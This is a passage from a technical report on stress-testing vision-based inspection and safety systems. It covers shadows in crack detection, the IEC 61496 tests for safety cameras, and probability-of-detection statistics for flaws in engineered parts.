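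Whether such a layer behaves like a real shadow depends on its colour. At their setting of 200 out of 255, the layer replaces about 78% of each pixel's value. A black layer turns 180 and 120 into 39 and 26, which preserves the ratio of 0.67. A dark grey layer with a level of 50 turns them into 78 and 65. This raises the ratio to 0.83, so the crack looks fainter than it would in a real shadow of that darkness. A tester can check this in minutes by comparing the ratio in the altered images with the ratio in a few photographs of real shadows.

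### Removing the shadow or training on it

The two main ways to deal with shadows in software are to remove them from the image before crack detection and to train the detector on shadowed images. Zhang and Liu's later study gives the clearest numbers on the second approach. Its score is the mean intersection over union across crack and background.

| Images used for training | Test without shadows | Test with shadows |
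|---|---|---|
| Without shadows | 77.51% | 57.87% |
| With software shadows | 72.61% | 75.38% |
| Generated from 4,776 images without shadows and 100 with | 75.06% | 75.03% |

The drop from 77.51% to 57.87% understates how much shadows impair crack detection, because half of the score comes from the background, which is easy to label. Zhang and Liu also report the share of correct pixels averaged over the two classes, from which one can calculate that the model found about 71% of the crack pixels without shadows and about 37% with them. The share of all pixels it labelled correctly fell only from 97.7% to 94.2%, because cracks cover so little of the image.

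Training on shadows recovered most of the loss but made the model worse on images without them, possibly because a model that has learned to ignore thin dark shapes also ignores some thin cracks. The model in the bottom row, which used both generated training images and a filter that strengthens edges, kept more of its accuracy in plain light. Most of its improvement on shadowed images came from the generated images, which raised the score to 73.96% on their own, while the filter alone raised it to 63.94%.

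Software generated all the shadows in these tests, and Zhang and Liu concede that these lack some of the complexity of real ones. The model in the middle row could have learned to recognise blurred ellipses and polygons in particular. Zhang and Liu show example pictures for real shadows but no scores. They leave wet roads for later work and expect them to be harder, because reflections add noise and further reduce contrast.

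Shadow removal doesn't require retraining the crack detector, but the program has to decide which dark pixels are shadow, and it may erase a crack if it gets this wrong. In the earlier example, it should restore the shadowed concrete from 90 to 180 and the shadowed crack from 60 to 120. If it treats the crack as a darker part of the shadow, it raises 60 to 180 as well, and the concrete looks sound in the resulting image.

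Muturi, Adu-Gyamfi and Kesse (2025), in *Complex Shadow Removal in Pavement Imagery*, tested how well a crack detector works after shadows are removed. They added shadows to pavement images, removed them with five programs, and ran the same detector on each result. Two of the five were versions of their own program, trained on images of 256 × 256 and 512 × 512 pixels. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how closely the repaired image matches the original without shadows, and a higher value means a closer match.

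| Image given to the crack detector | PSNR, seen from above | F1, seen from above | F1, seen at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowed image, not repaired | – | 43.7% | 33.7% |
| G2R-ShadowNet | 30.1 | 39.5% | 32.9% |
| SG-ShadowNet | 31.9 | 49.3% | 37.2% |
| DC-ShadowNet | 28.9 | 55.5% | 44.2% |
| Muturi and colleagues, 256 pixels | 30.0 | 39.5% | 47.3% |
| Muturi and colleagues, 512 pixels | 26.0 | 59.3% | 61.4% |

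For images taken from above, the detector performed worse with two of the five programs than with no repair. The program with the lowest PSNR gave the best crack detection, even though it visibly shifted the colours.

PSNR is a poor guide here because cracks cover so few pixels. Suppose that they fill 1% of an image and that a program restores the surface perfectly but paints over every crack, turning 120 into 180. The mean squared error is 0.01 × 60² = 36, and

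PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / 36) ≈ 32.6 decibels.

This program would have a higher PSNR than any in the table, but the miss rate after running it would be 100%. Anyone buying a shadow remover for inspection should ask for the miss rate on cracks and disregard how natural the repaired pictures look.

Zhang and Liu's 2024 network tries to avoid the problem by building shadow removal into the detector. It blends the original image with a corrected one, so some of the original always remains, and training penalises it for losing cracks. A further penalty pushes the blended image towards the brightness distribution of shadow-free images. That penalty alone wouldn't protect a crack, since erasing one that covers 1% of the pixels hardly changes the distribution.

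Muturi and colleagues did not train their crack detector on the images they tested, so their scores are useful mainly for comparison with each other. They also didn't compare shadow removal with training on shadowed images, and the two studies use different images and scores, so the evidence doesn't show which remedy is better. But training seems the safer default because it leaves the image unaltered for both the detector and the human reviewer. If a plant uses removal, it should run the detector on both the original and the altered image, and keep the original for the reviewer.

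According to *Complementary imaging for pavement cracking measurements*, most automated road survey systems need special lamps to keep out roadside shadows. Most of these lamps use lasers, which can be hazardous to people nearby or need their own power supply. Other systems use laser scanners to measure the depth of the surface, which *Deep Learning for Crack Detection* (2025) describes as more robust to changes in lighting. Both the lamps and the scanners cost far more than a camera on a drone.

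### Searching for the worst shadow

All these tests use shadows that someone photographed or a program placed at random. A worst-case search looks for the shadow that does the most harm. The tester first describes shadows with a few numbers. For the shadow of a railing on a bridge deck, four may be enough: position, angle, width and darkness. The tester then sets limits on these numbers, such as the angles that the sun can produce at that site and the darkness of shadows in real photographs. A program tries shadows within those limits on an image of a cracked deck, using the detector's scores so far to choose each new shadow.

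With S again for the detector's score and θ for the threshold, let P be the set of allowed shadows and x_p the image x with shadow p. Random sampling estimates the share of shadows in P for which S(x_p) ≤ θ, that is, how often the detector misses the crack. The search looks for

min S(x_p) over all p in P.

If the minimum is at or below θ, at least one allowed shadow makes the detector miss the crack. For uncracked concrete, the tester looks for the maximum instead, to find a shadow that causes a false alarm.

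Random sampling is inefficient at finding small weak regions. If one shadow in 1,000 hides the crack, a sample of 300 random shadows will include no harmful ones about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). A search can do better if the score falls gradually as the shadow approaches the harmful position, because each trial then helps show where to place the next shadow. If the score drops suddenly instead, earlier trials give little guidance and the search may be no better than chance.

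Most research on worst cases has changed individual pixels instead. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a model go wrong, often so slightly that people don't notice. In a grey image of 256 × 256 pixels, an attacker can set 65,536 values separately, compared with four for the railing. That much freedom is nearly always enough to find an error in an unprotected model. But no railing or cloud produces such a pattern, so a bridge engineer can't learn from it which conditions to avoid. A harmful shadow is more useful to the engineer because it has a position and an angle and can be photographed.

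### Traffic signs under a triangle

In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) showed that such a restricted search can be effective. They tested two networks that recognise traffic signs, one on 16 classes of American signs and the other on 43 classes of German signs. Each shadow was a single triangle, and the search used only the images and the network's scores.

To keep the shadows plausible, Zhong and colleagues measured 400 photographs of real shadows. Lightness inside the shadows was on average 43% of that outside, while the two colour values were 99% and 90% of those outside, so the team changed only the lightness. The table gives the share of test images for which the search found a triangular shadow that made the network misread the sign.

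| Lightness left in the shadow | American signs | German signs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 97.37% |
| 43% (average of real shadows) | 98.23% | 90.47% |
| 70% | 72.71% | 66.73% |

Lightness is scaled to human perception, so it falls more slowly than the amount of light reflected. A fairly bright surface that keeps 43% of its lightness reflects less than a fifth of the light it did before, and one that keeps 70% reflects less than half. All three rows therefore describe darker shadows than the half shadow in the concrete example. The results also depend on which shadow shapes are allowed. With nine-sided shadows, the search succeeded on 97.59% of the German signs, but Zhong and colleagues considered such shapes unnatural.

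The networks read about 99% of the signs correctly without added shadows, so ordinary test accuracy didn't reveal the weakness. The study doesn't give the error rate for triangles placed at random, so we can't tell whether harmful shadows are rare or whether almost any dark triangle would cause a misreading. The search needed about 91 trials on average for the American signs and 127 for the German ones, which suggests that harmful shadows aren't extremely rare.

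Zhong and colleagues then retrained both networks with a random shadow on every training image. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 0.1 points. The search still succeeded on about 59% of the American signs and 74% of the German ones, though it needed many more trials (about 850 and 465, respectively). Random shadows in training evidently removed many of the weak regions but left others. The same could be true of the crack detectors that Zhang and Liu trained on random ellipses and polygons, and an average over more random shadows would not reveal it.

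Later work has tested the shadow removers themselves. The survey *Single-Image Shadow Removal Using Deep Learning* (2024) describes an attack that adapts its changes to the brightness of each pixel, and a first benchmark of how well removal networks withstand it. The attack is again pixel-level noise, so it provides little evidence about natural conditions. But a remover is a learned model with failures of its own, so a plant that puts one in front of its crack detector has two models to test.

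### A plant has no adversary

One objection to searching for the worst case is that nobody is trying to fool a bridge inspection. The worst shadow within the limits may require a railing angle that doesn't exist on the bridge, or may fall for only a minute on a day when no one is taking photographs. Money spent on that case can't go towards lens dirt or dim light, which affect the inspection every week. Training against extreme shadows could also lower accuracy in ordinary light, as it did for Zhang and Liu.

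A search that succeeds on 98% of images is a good reason not to use the search as a pass mark, because nearly every classifier would fail and the result wouldn't help anyone choose between them. A test would be more informative if it recorded the lightest shadow that causes an error on each image, much as Pettersen and Zhu recorded the lowest strength of fog or rain.

Searching for the worst shadow can still be worthwhile, because the range of similar shadows around it matters more than the shadow itself. If the search finds a miss when a railing's shadow runs along a crack, the tester can vary the shadow's angle and position slightly in each direction. If the miss disappears after a change of half a degree, it probably matters little. If it persists over ten degrees, the detector has trouble with any shadow edge close to a crack, and the next step is to cast a real shadow on cracked concrete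 and photograph it. Random tests could easily have missed that range of shadows.

The sun's position is also less random than the objection implies. At a given hour and date, it is nearly the same every year. If a drone surveys a bridge at ten o'clock on the first Tuesday of every June, on clear mornings the railing's shadow will fall almost exactly where it did the year before. A badly placed crack could then go unseen year after year, even if only one in 1,000 of the shadows the tester allowed would cause the classifier to miss it. A second flight in the afternoon, when the shadow has moved, could reveal the crack.

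## Cameras that guard machines: the IEC tests for light and dirt

A camera that guards a robot must detect a person and stop the machine within a fraction of a second, whereas a drone that misses a crack may find it on a later flight. Engineers built these safety cameras before learned person detectors were common, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, published tests for them. The tests specify many of the disturbances in lux and millimetres, units that ImageNet-C's severity levels lack.

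IEC 61496-1, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2020), sets the general rules for devices that detect people near machines without touching them. Part 4-2, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2022), adds rules for single cameras that detect an object when it hides part of a known pattern, such as a checkerboard. Part 4-3 covers stereo cameras, which compare two or more views to locate an object. India adopted Part 4-3 unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024).

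Neither kind of camera has to recognise a person, so a crate in the wrong place stops the machine just as an arm does. Both parts exclude "complex classification or differentiation of the object detected", which is what a learned person detector does.

### From a step into the zone to a stopped robot

One example in Part 4-3 is a robot with walls or fences on two sides and a stereo camera covering the other two. The camera monitors a detection zone, a volume of space around the robot. When it detects an object there, at least two output switches go to the OFF-state, which stops the robot and keeps it from starting again. Part 1 defines a "failure to danger" as a failure that prevents or delays this switch-off. A false alarm only interrupts production, though workers may be tempted to bypass a device that stops the robot too often.

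The zone has to reach far enough out for the robot to stop before the person arrives. Part 4-3 calculates the distance as

S₀ = K × T + C + C_tz + d,

where K is the person's speed, T the time from entering the zone to the robot's standstill, C the distance an arm can reach ahead of the body, C_tz a margin for the camera's position errors, and d the size of the object used in the test. The last term is needed because the device may not react until the whole object is inside the zone. For detecting whole bodies, K is 1,600 mm per second and C is 850 mm. If the robot stops within half a second, the margin is 100 mm and the test object measures 200 mm, the distance is

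1,600 × 0.5 + 850 + 100 + 200 = 1,950 mm.

Every extra tenth of a second adds 160 mm, so a detector that waits for several images to agree needs more floor space.

### Plain shapes in place of people

The tests use standard objects, called test pieces, that stand in for parts of the body. The supplier states the smallest object the device can detect, which can be no larger than 200 mm, and provides the matching test pieces.

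| Part of the body | Test piece in Part 4-3 |
|---|---|
| Finger | Cylinder, 14 mm in diameter |
| Hand | Cone widening from 20 to 40 mm over 160 mm |
| Arm | Cone widening from 40 to 55 mm over 180 mm, then a 55 mm cylinder, 440 mm long in all |
| Leg | Cone widening from 50 to 117 mm over 1 metre |
| Whole body | Sphere of up to 200 mm on a thin rod |

The sphere represents the thickness of a body. Testers place the piece in front of a grey background that reflects 27% to 33% of the light. The piece is grey within the same range, black (reflecting under 5%), white (over 70%) or covered in the retro-reflective material of high-visibility clothing, which sends light back towards its source. They test each surface at the maximum, middle and minimum distances, both in the centre and in a corner of the image, which makes 24 combinations.

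The device must detect the piece within the stated response time, whether the piece is still or moving at up to 1.6 metres per second. In a separate endurance test, the device must keep detecting a piece that stays in the zone for 96 hours. This would reveal a program that gradually comes to treat motionless objects as background.

Another test covers repeating patterns, which can confuse stereo vision. To measure distance, the program has to find the same point in both images, and on a checkerboard or grid it can easily match the wrong square. Suppliers have to work out which patterns would be worst for their device and test with those. If a pattern makes detection impossible, the outputs must switch off and stay off. If it only makes detection worse than stated, they must do so within 5 seconds.

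### Lamps, sunlight and shadow

In the light tests, the device must keep working normally under moderate disturbances, which in effect means that it stops the machine for the test piece and not for the light. Under stronger disturbances, it may stop the machine needlessly but must not fail to danger. The table gives the main tests in Part 4-3.

| Disturbance | Level | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamp, beam moving across the background | 1,500 lx | Keep working |
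| Shadow on the background | 1,500 lx outside it, at most 750 lx inside | Keep working |
| Incandescent lamp shining on the camera | 1,500 lx | Keep working |
| Fluorescent lamps shining on the camera | 750 lx | Keep working |
| Dim light | 100 lx | Keep working |
| Incandescent lamp on the background or the camera | 3,000 lx | No failure to danger |
| Fluorescent lamps shining on the camera | 3,000 lx | No failure to danger |
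| Laser pointer aimed at the camera | 0.7 to 1 mW | No failure to danger |
| Direct sunlight on the background | 100,000 lx | No failure to danger |
| Fading light | From 100 lx down until the outputs switch off | No failure to danger |

The last items on the list are flashing beacons, a laser spot on the background and, for devices that project a light pattern, a second device of the same design. The supplier may submit an analysis of the optics and electronics instead of a sunlight test.

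These levels do not fully cover glare. Part 4-3 has a general requirement that direct sunlight cause no failure to danger, but its sunlight test lights the background. Apart from the laser pointer, the strongest light aimed at the camera itself at a stated level is 3,000 lx, and low sun through a factory window can be many times brighter. The supplier's own analysis may show that further tests are needed, and Part 4-3 warns that outdoor use can also require more tests.

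For the shadow test, the tester holds a ball in front of the lamp, outside the zone, so that its shadow falls on the background. The shadow must be larger than the smallest object the device can detect but cover less than half of the area behind the smallest detection zone. The device must keep working with a test piece at the maximum distance, in the centre and in a corner of the image.

A stereo camera can distinguish a shadow from a person by height. If two cameras with a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels hang 4 metres above the floor and 20 centimetres apart, a point on the floor appears 1,000 × 0.2 / 4 = 50 pixels further to one side in one image than in the other. The edge of a shadow on the floor shifts by the same 50 pixels. A shoulder 1.5 metres above the floor is only 2.5 metres from the cameras, so it shifts by 80 pixels. The program can dismiss the shadow, however dark it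 is, because it has no height. A learned detector that works from a single image has to tell the two apart by appearance.

The shadow test is fairly easy. It uses a white test piece on a grey background, although people at work often wear dark clothes. The shadow also only has to halve the light, whereas the real shadows that Zhong and colleagues photographed removed much more on average. Part 4-2 is more demanding in one respect, because it requires the tester to move the piece through the shadow, which Part 4-3 does not.

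### Dirt, covered windows and a thin rod

Part 4-3 specifies how the device must respond to dirt and how quickly, but not how much dirt to test with. If dirt on the camera's window makes the stated detection impossible, the outputs must switch off within the normal response time. If it only makes detection worse than stated, they must switch off within 5 seconds. The same rules apply to smoke and dust inside the detection zone. The supplier analyses the design and decides which dirt tests are appropriate, if any. The standard gives particles, water drops and dust as examples. Part 4-2 includes a note under its dirt test that specific procedures "will be developed".

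Two laboratories could therefore test the same camera with very different amounts of dust and both follow the standard. A common test would need a specified type of dust, a measured loss of light through the window and a fixed position for the dirt. The 5-second limit is also suited only to dirt that builds up slowly. A person moving at 1.6 metres per second crosses the 1,950 mm in the earlier example in about 1.2 seconds. If oil splashes onto the window just before someone steps into the zone, the robot could still be running when they reach it.

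The test for covered windows is much more exact. The tester places an opaque disc 10 mm across on each window in turn, where it affects detection most, and then covers the entire window. Each time, the device must either switch off within 5 seconds or detect as well as before. If it has switched off, pressing the restart button or turning the power off and on must not start the machine. If the device has a restart interlock, which prevents automatic restarts, the outputs must stay off even after the tester removes the cover.

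Optical occlusion occurs when a small object in the scene blocks the view of a larger one. The standard obstacle is a dark rod 5 mm thick and at least 300 mm long. The tester places it as close to the device as possible, at right angles to one camera's line of sight, and moves a black test piece behind it at the maximum distance. The device must detect the piece or switch off for as long as the rod is there.

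A 5 mm rod may seem harmless, but its effect grows with distance. If it is 10 centimetres from a lens, it covers a strip at 4 metres that is about

5 mm × 4,000 / 100 = 200 mm wide,

which is the full width of the sphere that represents a body. A loose cable near one lens could therefore hide a person from that camera, and the device can't measure a distance with only one view.

### Why a plain sphere can be enough

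The scheme tests a device in a few dozen situations and then allows it to protect people in all others. This makes sense if detection depends mainly on how many pixels an object covers and how much its brightness differs from the background. An object looks smallest at the maximum distance, and lenses usually perform worst in the corners of the image. If detection always gets harder as size and contrast fall, the hardest case lies at the edge of the permitted range, and a device that passes there should pass everywhere else.

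An annex to Part 4-3 calculates the contrast for a sphere. In a high hall with lamps spread evenly over the ceiling, a patch of the sphere's surface has the brightness

I(φ) = I × (1 + cos φ) / 2,

where φ is the angle between the direction the patch faces and straight up. The top has the full brightness I, the sides have half of it and the underside is dark. Contrast is lowest when the camera looks from the same direction as the light, which is the situation of a camera on the ceiling. It reaches its theoretical minimum when the average grey level of the image is the same with and without the sphere.

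The formula also gives the reflectance at which this happens. When the sphere is seen from above, cos φ averages 2/3 over its disc in the image, so its average brightness is (1 + 2/3) / 2 ≈ 0.83 of that of a flat floor of the same material. A sphere with 1.2 times the floor's reflectance therefore matches the floor's brightness on average. It remains visible only because its centre is brighter than the floor and its rim is darker.

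The low-contrast test uses a grey test piece on a grey background, and both may reflect between 27% and 33% of the light. Under this lighting, a 33% sphere on a 27% floor is on average only about 2% brighter than the floor. A 27% sphere on a 33% floor is about 32% darker. Both satisfy the standard's definition of low contrast, but the second is a much easier test. Anyone comparing two devices should therefore ask for the measured reflectances.

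A device must detect a test piece in the zone with a probability of at least 1 − 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or at most about three misses in ten million. By the zero-failure calculation, showing this directly would take more than ten million independent trials without a miss. Part 4-3 instead treats a miss as an error in measuring position. Because the measured distance varies at random, a test piece exactly at the edge of the zone appears to be outside it half of the time. The supplier therefore adds a tolerance zone, a margin where the device also reacts to objects, and makes it five standard deviations of that error deep. If the errors follow a normal distribution, only 2.9 in ten million exceed this margin.

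To estimate the standard deviation, the supplier can measure the distance to a grey piece 1,000 times at the maximum distance, in the corner of the image. If the standard deviation is 20 mm, the margin of five standard deviations is 100 mm, plus any constant error. But in 1,000 measurements, usually only one or two errors exceed three standard deviations in the dangerous direction, and practically none come near five. The figure of 2.9 in ten million therefore depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. It covers random measurement error but not hardware faults, as the annex points out. It also excludes other kinds of error, such as matching the wrong square of a checkerboard.

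### The same tests on a learned person detector

With a stereo camera, a grey sphere on a rod is a fair substitute for a person because the program measures where an object is, regardless of what it is. If a manufacturer replaces that program with a network trained on images of people, the network may correctly ignore the sphere. It would then fail the test even if it detected every worker. The manufacturer could add pictures of the sphere to the training data, but a pass would then show only that the network recognises spheres.

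Part 4-3 allows other test pieces if an analysis shows that they are appropriate, so a laboratory could use mannequins or volunteers, but it would have to decide which ones. A learned detector may do well on people who stand upright but miss someone who kneels beside a pallet or carries a large sheet of cardboard. Testing 10 postures, 10 sets of clothing and 10 lighting conditions at the six standard positions would involve 6,000 combinations, and testing each one once would still provide little information about its miss rate.

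Engineers can shorten such a list if they know which cases are hardest. For a learned model, there may be no such order, because its performance need not fall steadily as conditions get worse, as Pettersen and Zhu's results with artificial snow showed. A person detector could pass at 100 lx and at 1,500 lx but miss people at 400 lx, where a particular floor and jacket happen to look alike. Similarly, one round shadow is a reasonable test of a device that measures height, but a network could pass it and still fail on shadows like Zhong and colleagues' triangles.

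The probability calculation doesn't apply to learned detectors either. Repeated measurements of the distance to a sphere vary slightly around an average, but a learned detector's misses tend to cluster on particular people, postures and backgrounds. If it misses people who kneel, it may miss the same kneeling worker in every image, and taking more images per second wouldn't help.

A laboratory test result applies only to the design tested. Retraining changes the network's weights, which can change its output on any image, including those it classified correctly before, even though the camera and housing are the same. Rerunning a large set of recorded images after every update would catch some of these changes with little effort. The physical tests would still be necessary if the new version responded differently to glare or dirt.

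The definitions in Part 1 also fit learned models poorly. Part 1 defines a failure as the end of an item's ability to perform a required function, and notes that this concept does not apply to items that consist only of software. A network that overlooks a kneeling worker may never have been able to detect one, in which case the miss is not a failure under this definition. Suppliers must also consider image sensor faults such as stuck pixels, mixed-up rows and a frozen picture, but a list of hardware faults cannot cover a posture missing from the training data.

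None of this rules out learned detectors near machines, but much depends on what the detector is allowed to do. If a stereo camera stops the robot for any object and the network can only slow the robot earlier, the stereo protection remains in place when the network misses something. If the network can cancel a stop when it identifies the object as a trolley, a worker it mistakes for a trolley has no protection left. The second arrangement is more attractive commercially because it avoids needless stops, but it needs far stronger evidence.

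### Parts of the tests worth keeping

The disturbances are as relevant to a network as to a stereo program. A laboratory can keep the lamps, the light levels, the 10 mm disc and the 5 mm rod, and replace the sphere with people or mannequins. It should also test the levels between the extremes and vary the shape of the shadow. Because the settings are physical, another laboratory can repeat the test with its own lamps.

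The rule that loss of vision must stop the machine is even more important for a learned person detector than for a stereo camera, because the detector finds nobody in a black image. To meet the requirement to switch off when someone covers the window, the designer has to add a separate check. This check should not depend on the network's answer, because "no person" is the correct answer for an empty floor and also the likely one for a covered lens.

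Fault monitoring is useful for the same reason. If the picture freezes while the floor is empty, the network will report an empty floor indefinitely. If the camera numbers its images, a program can catch this by checking that the numbers advance. Part 4-3 mentions reference objects that help the device detect slower changes, such as ageing and drift. When drift would reduce detection below the stated level, the device has to recognize this within 5 seconds and lock itself out of normal operation. A few markers at the edge of the floor could provide a simple check for degradation, but they would reveal dirt only on the parts of the window through which the camera sees them.

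### Rules for functions that learn

Where the 61496 series lacks a rule, both Part 1 and Part 4-3 refer suppliers to IEC TS 62998-1. This matters for learned detectors because the 61496 series does not cover classification. IEC TS 62998-1 belongs to a series on safety-related sensors for protecting people. Since 2023, that series has included a part on sensor technologies and algorithms, which is available in India as IS 17520 (Part 3).

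The camera standards may also change soon. IEC's catalogue gives 2026 as the stability date of Part 4-3, after which the committee can confirm, amend, replace or withdraw it. The Estonian catalogue already lists a 2026 draft of a new Part 1.

Other documents deal with machine learning directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, classifies systems by how a safety function uses AI and how far existing safety methods can be applied to the technology. It offers guidance but sets no requirements, which the ISO/IEC TS 22440 project was intended to add.

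The European edition of Part 1 supports the Machinery Directive of 2006. The EU adopted Regulation 2023/1230 to replace that directive and set January 2027 as its date of application. The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. In its original 2024 version, the EU's AI Act classed AI safety components as high-risk if product laws such as this one required outside assessment. Manufacturers and regulators could dispute whether "self-evolving" covers a person detector whose weights the manufacturer fixes before sale. Such a detector doesn't change while it guards the robot, but a yearly update could change which workers it misses.

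## Flaw detection in nuclear and aerospace parts: probability of detection

The tests for safety cameras use a few objects of fixed size. Cracks in an aircraft engine or a reactor pipe vary in size, and any inspection misses some of the small ones. Inspectors in these industries therefore measure the probability of detection (POD), the chance that an inspection finds a flaw, as a function of the flaw's size.

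The main guide is the US Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-1823A* (2009), which covers engines, airframes and ground vehicles. It tells testers to look for the largest crack the system can miss rather than the smallest it can find. Engineers use this size to schedule inspections. They assume that a crack this large remains in the part after an inspection, calculate how many flights it would take to become dangerous, and inspect the part again well before then. For the same reason, Lindgren's *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics* calls for statistical bounds on the performance of any AI that analyses inspection data.

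### From hits and misses to a flaw size

The testers collect parts with flaws of known size, mix them with sound parts, and record for each flaw whether the inspection finds it (a hit) or not (a miss). They then fit a logistic curve to the records:

ln[POD / (1 − POD)] = b₀ + b₁ ln(a),

where a is the size of the flaw. The left side, the logit of POD, is the logarithm of the odds of detection. For any choice of b₀ and b₁, the curve assigns a probability to each recorded hit and miss. The program multiplies these probabilities together and chooses the values that make the product as large as possible.

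The flaw size at which the probability-of-detection curve reaches 90% is called a90. Because it is estimated from limited data, it is too small about half of the time. Engineers therefore use a larger value, a90/95, which exceeds the true 90% size in 95% of similar tests. To find it, the program calculates the 90% size for every curve that fits the records almost as well as the best one, then uses the largest.

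The Department of Defense recommends at least 60 flaws for hit-or-miss data and says that 120 give a much more precise result. Most of the flaws should be in the size range where the POD curve rises, because a crack that everyone finds or everyone misses adds little information. A good POD experiment therefore produces plenty of misses, whereas the zero-failure test ends at the first miss. Fitting a POD curve also requires the size of every flaw, so crack datasets such as SDNET2018, whose folders record only whether a crack is present, would need new measurements.

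ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* describes the same analysis. A companion practice, E3023, covers inspections that produce a measurable signal, such as the strength of an echo. Both kinds of result depend on the analyst's choice of model. In one of the Department of Defense's examples, a90/95 is 5.0 mm if the analyst uses the flaw's size and 5.3 mm with its logarithm. The department warns against trying several models and keeping the smallest answer. The exact shape of the S-curve matters less. According to the website of AFGROW, a crack-growth program, the logistic curve is practically indistinguishable from the main alternative, the cumulative lognormal.

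### Twenty-nine flaws without a miss

A simpler method applies the zero-failure test described at the beginning of the report to flaws of a single size, with a 10% limit on the miss rate. Since 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047, an inspection that finds 29 independent flaws in a row has shown a POD above 90% at that size, with 95% confidence.

Under what engineers call the 29-flaw rule, an inspection must find all 29 flaws to pass. As with other zero-failure tests, many good inspections fail it. A tester who allows one miss needs 46 flaws.

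Engineers can accept a 10% miss rate for cracks in an engine part because a growing crack goes through several inspections. If each inspection independently finds 90% of cracks, only one crack in 1,000 gets past three inspections. But a learned model may miss the same crack for the same reason each time, for example if a drone always flies at ten o'clock, when the crack is in shadow. The crack's growth between inspections makes it easier to detect, but only testing can show by how much.

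### A shadow in millimetres

POD can express the effect of a stress condition as a change in the smallest flaw an inspection finds reliably. Suppose that a camera system for turbine blades has b₁ = 3 and, in normal light, b₀ = 0, with a in millimetres. The odds of detection are then simply a³. A 1 mm crack has odds of 1 to 1 (a POD of 50%) and a 2 mm crack has odds of 8 to 1 (89%). A POD of 90% requires odds of 9 to 1, so

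a90 = ∛9 ≈ 2.1 mm.

Now suppose that a shadow lowers b₀ to −1.5. This multiplies the odds at every size by e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22, and

a90 = e^((2.197 + 1.5) / 3) ≈ 3.4 mm,

where 2.197 is the logarithm of 9.

| Crack length | POD in normal light | POD in shadow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 50% | 18% |
| 2 mm | 89% | 64% |
| 3 mm | 96% | 86% |
| 4 mm | 98% | 93% |

Because of this result, an engineer must start the crack growth calculation at 3.4 mm instead of 2.1 mm, so the plant must either inspect more often or remove the shadow. The engineer could not work this out from a fall in AUROC from 0.97 to 0.93.

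The same 60 cracks can be used for both normal light and shadow, because the Department of Defense has testers inspect the complete set of specimens under every condition. Shadow adds one term to the formula, −1.5 × s, where s is 1 in shadow and 0 otherwise. For inspections that produce images, the department lists brightness, contrast and ambient lighting among the variables to consider, and it also mentions contamination from service. Dirt is harder to include because ASTM assumes that nothing obstructs the flaws in the test set, so a POD curve from clean blades provides no evidence about detection on oily ones.

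The example assumes that the shadow reduces the odds of detection by the same factor for every crack size, which the tester has to check. A shadow may affect short cracks more than long ones, in which case b₁ changes too. It may also hide some cracks completely. If 15% of cracks lie where the shadow is too dark for the camera to record anything, POD can't exceed 85% however long the cracks are, and a90 does not exist. A program that fits an ordinary logistic curve may still report an a90. The Department of Defense mentions models with an upper limit below 100%, and testers should try one when stress-testing a camera.

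### A network and three inspectors listen to a weld

The best-known application of POD to a learned detector uses ultrasonic data. In *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning*, Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues (2019) scanned a stainless-steel pipe weld containing three manufactured fatigue cracks, 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 mm deep. Software extracted the cracks' echoes, scaled many of them down to imitate smaller cracks, and inserted them at new places in the scan. This produced 20,000 training images. The team then tested the detector and three experienced inspectors on the same 200 new images, 86 of which contained cracks.

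| | a90/95 (mm) | False calls |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector 1 | 3.0 | 36 |
| Inspector 2 | 2.7 | 917 |
| Inspector 3 | 5.6 | 2 |
| Network | 0.9 | 0 |

The network found every crack, and Virkkunen and colleagues call its performance superhuman. The 0.9 mm in the table is the size of the smallest crack it found, which was also the smallest in the test, so it is not an a90/95 in the usual sense. When there are no misses, the fit doesn't converge, because raising the curve always makes the records more probable. To obtain a curve, the team added 30 misses of zero-size cracks to everyone's results. ASTM accepts an analysis only if the fit converges on the data, so under its practice this test would need smaller cracks.

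The 86 images also come from only three cracks. Finding all 86 would rule out a miss rate above 3.4% if the images were independent, but finding three independent cracks rules out only a rate above 63%. The training images contained altered copies of the same three cracks, so the test doesn't show whether the network can find a crack it wasn't trained on. Virkkunen and colleagues acknowledge that three flaws can't capture natural variation and don't expect the network to work on cracks in general. They did show that a network can learn to separate crack echoes from the noise of a difficult weld, a task at which simple signal thresholds had been much worse than people.

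There is less evidence for cameras. *A Statistical Framework for Improved Automatic Flaw Detection in Nondestructive Evaluation Images* (2017) uses infrared images of parts that a machine vibrates until the cracks warm up. It compares the POD curves of three detection algorithms, including on images that software had degraded 20 times for each flaw size. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) calculates a90 and a90/95 for a person judging images of welds. *From Method-Centric Optimisation to Failure-Oriented Robustness* (Zhou, Ang and colleagues, 2026) did test learned models, on surface images of turbine blades and on X-ray CT images, but used measures other than POD.

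| Study | Data | Who or what judged it | POD curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virkkunen and colleagues | Ultrasonic | Network and people | Yes, with added misses |
| *A Statistical Framework* | Infrared camera | Three algorithms | Yes |
| *Model-Assisted* study | Weld images | People | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues | Blade surface images, X-ray CT | Learned models | No |

None of the four fits a POD curve to a learned model's decisions on ordinary photographs, which is the case that matters most for the blade bench. Targeted augmentation raised one of Zhou and colleagues' detectors from 0.290 to 0.599 in mean average precision, which summarizes how well a detector finds and locates flaws. The improvement is large, but it doesn't show whether the remaining misses are scratches or 5 mm cracks. Zhou and colleagues classify changes in lighting as a loss of information before learning begins, and judge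 the remedy by image quality instead of detection. That is risky, because among Muturi and colleagues' shadow-removal programs, the one with the worst image-quality score gave the best crack detection.

### The European practice for frozen networks

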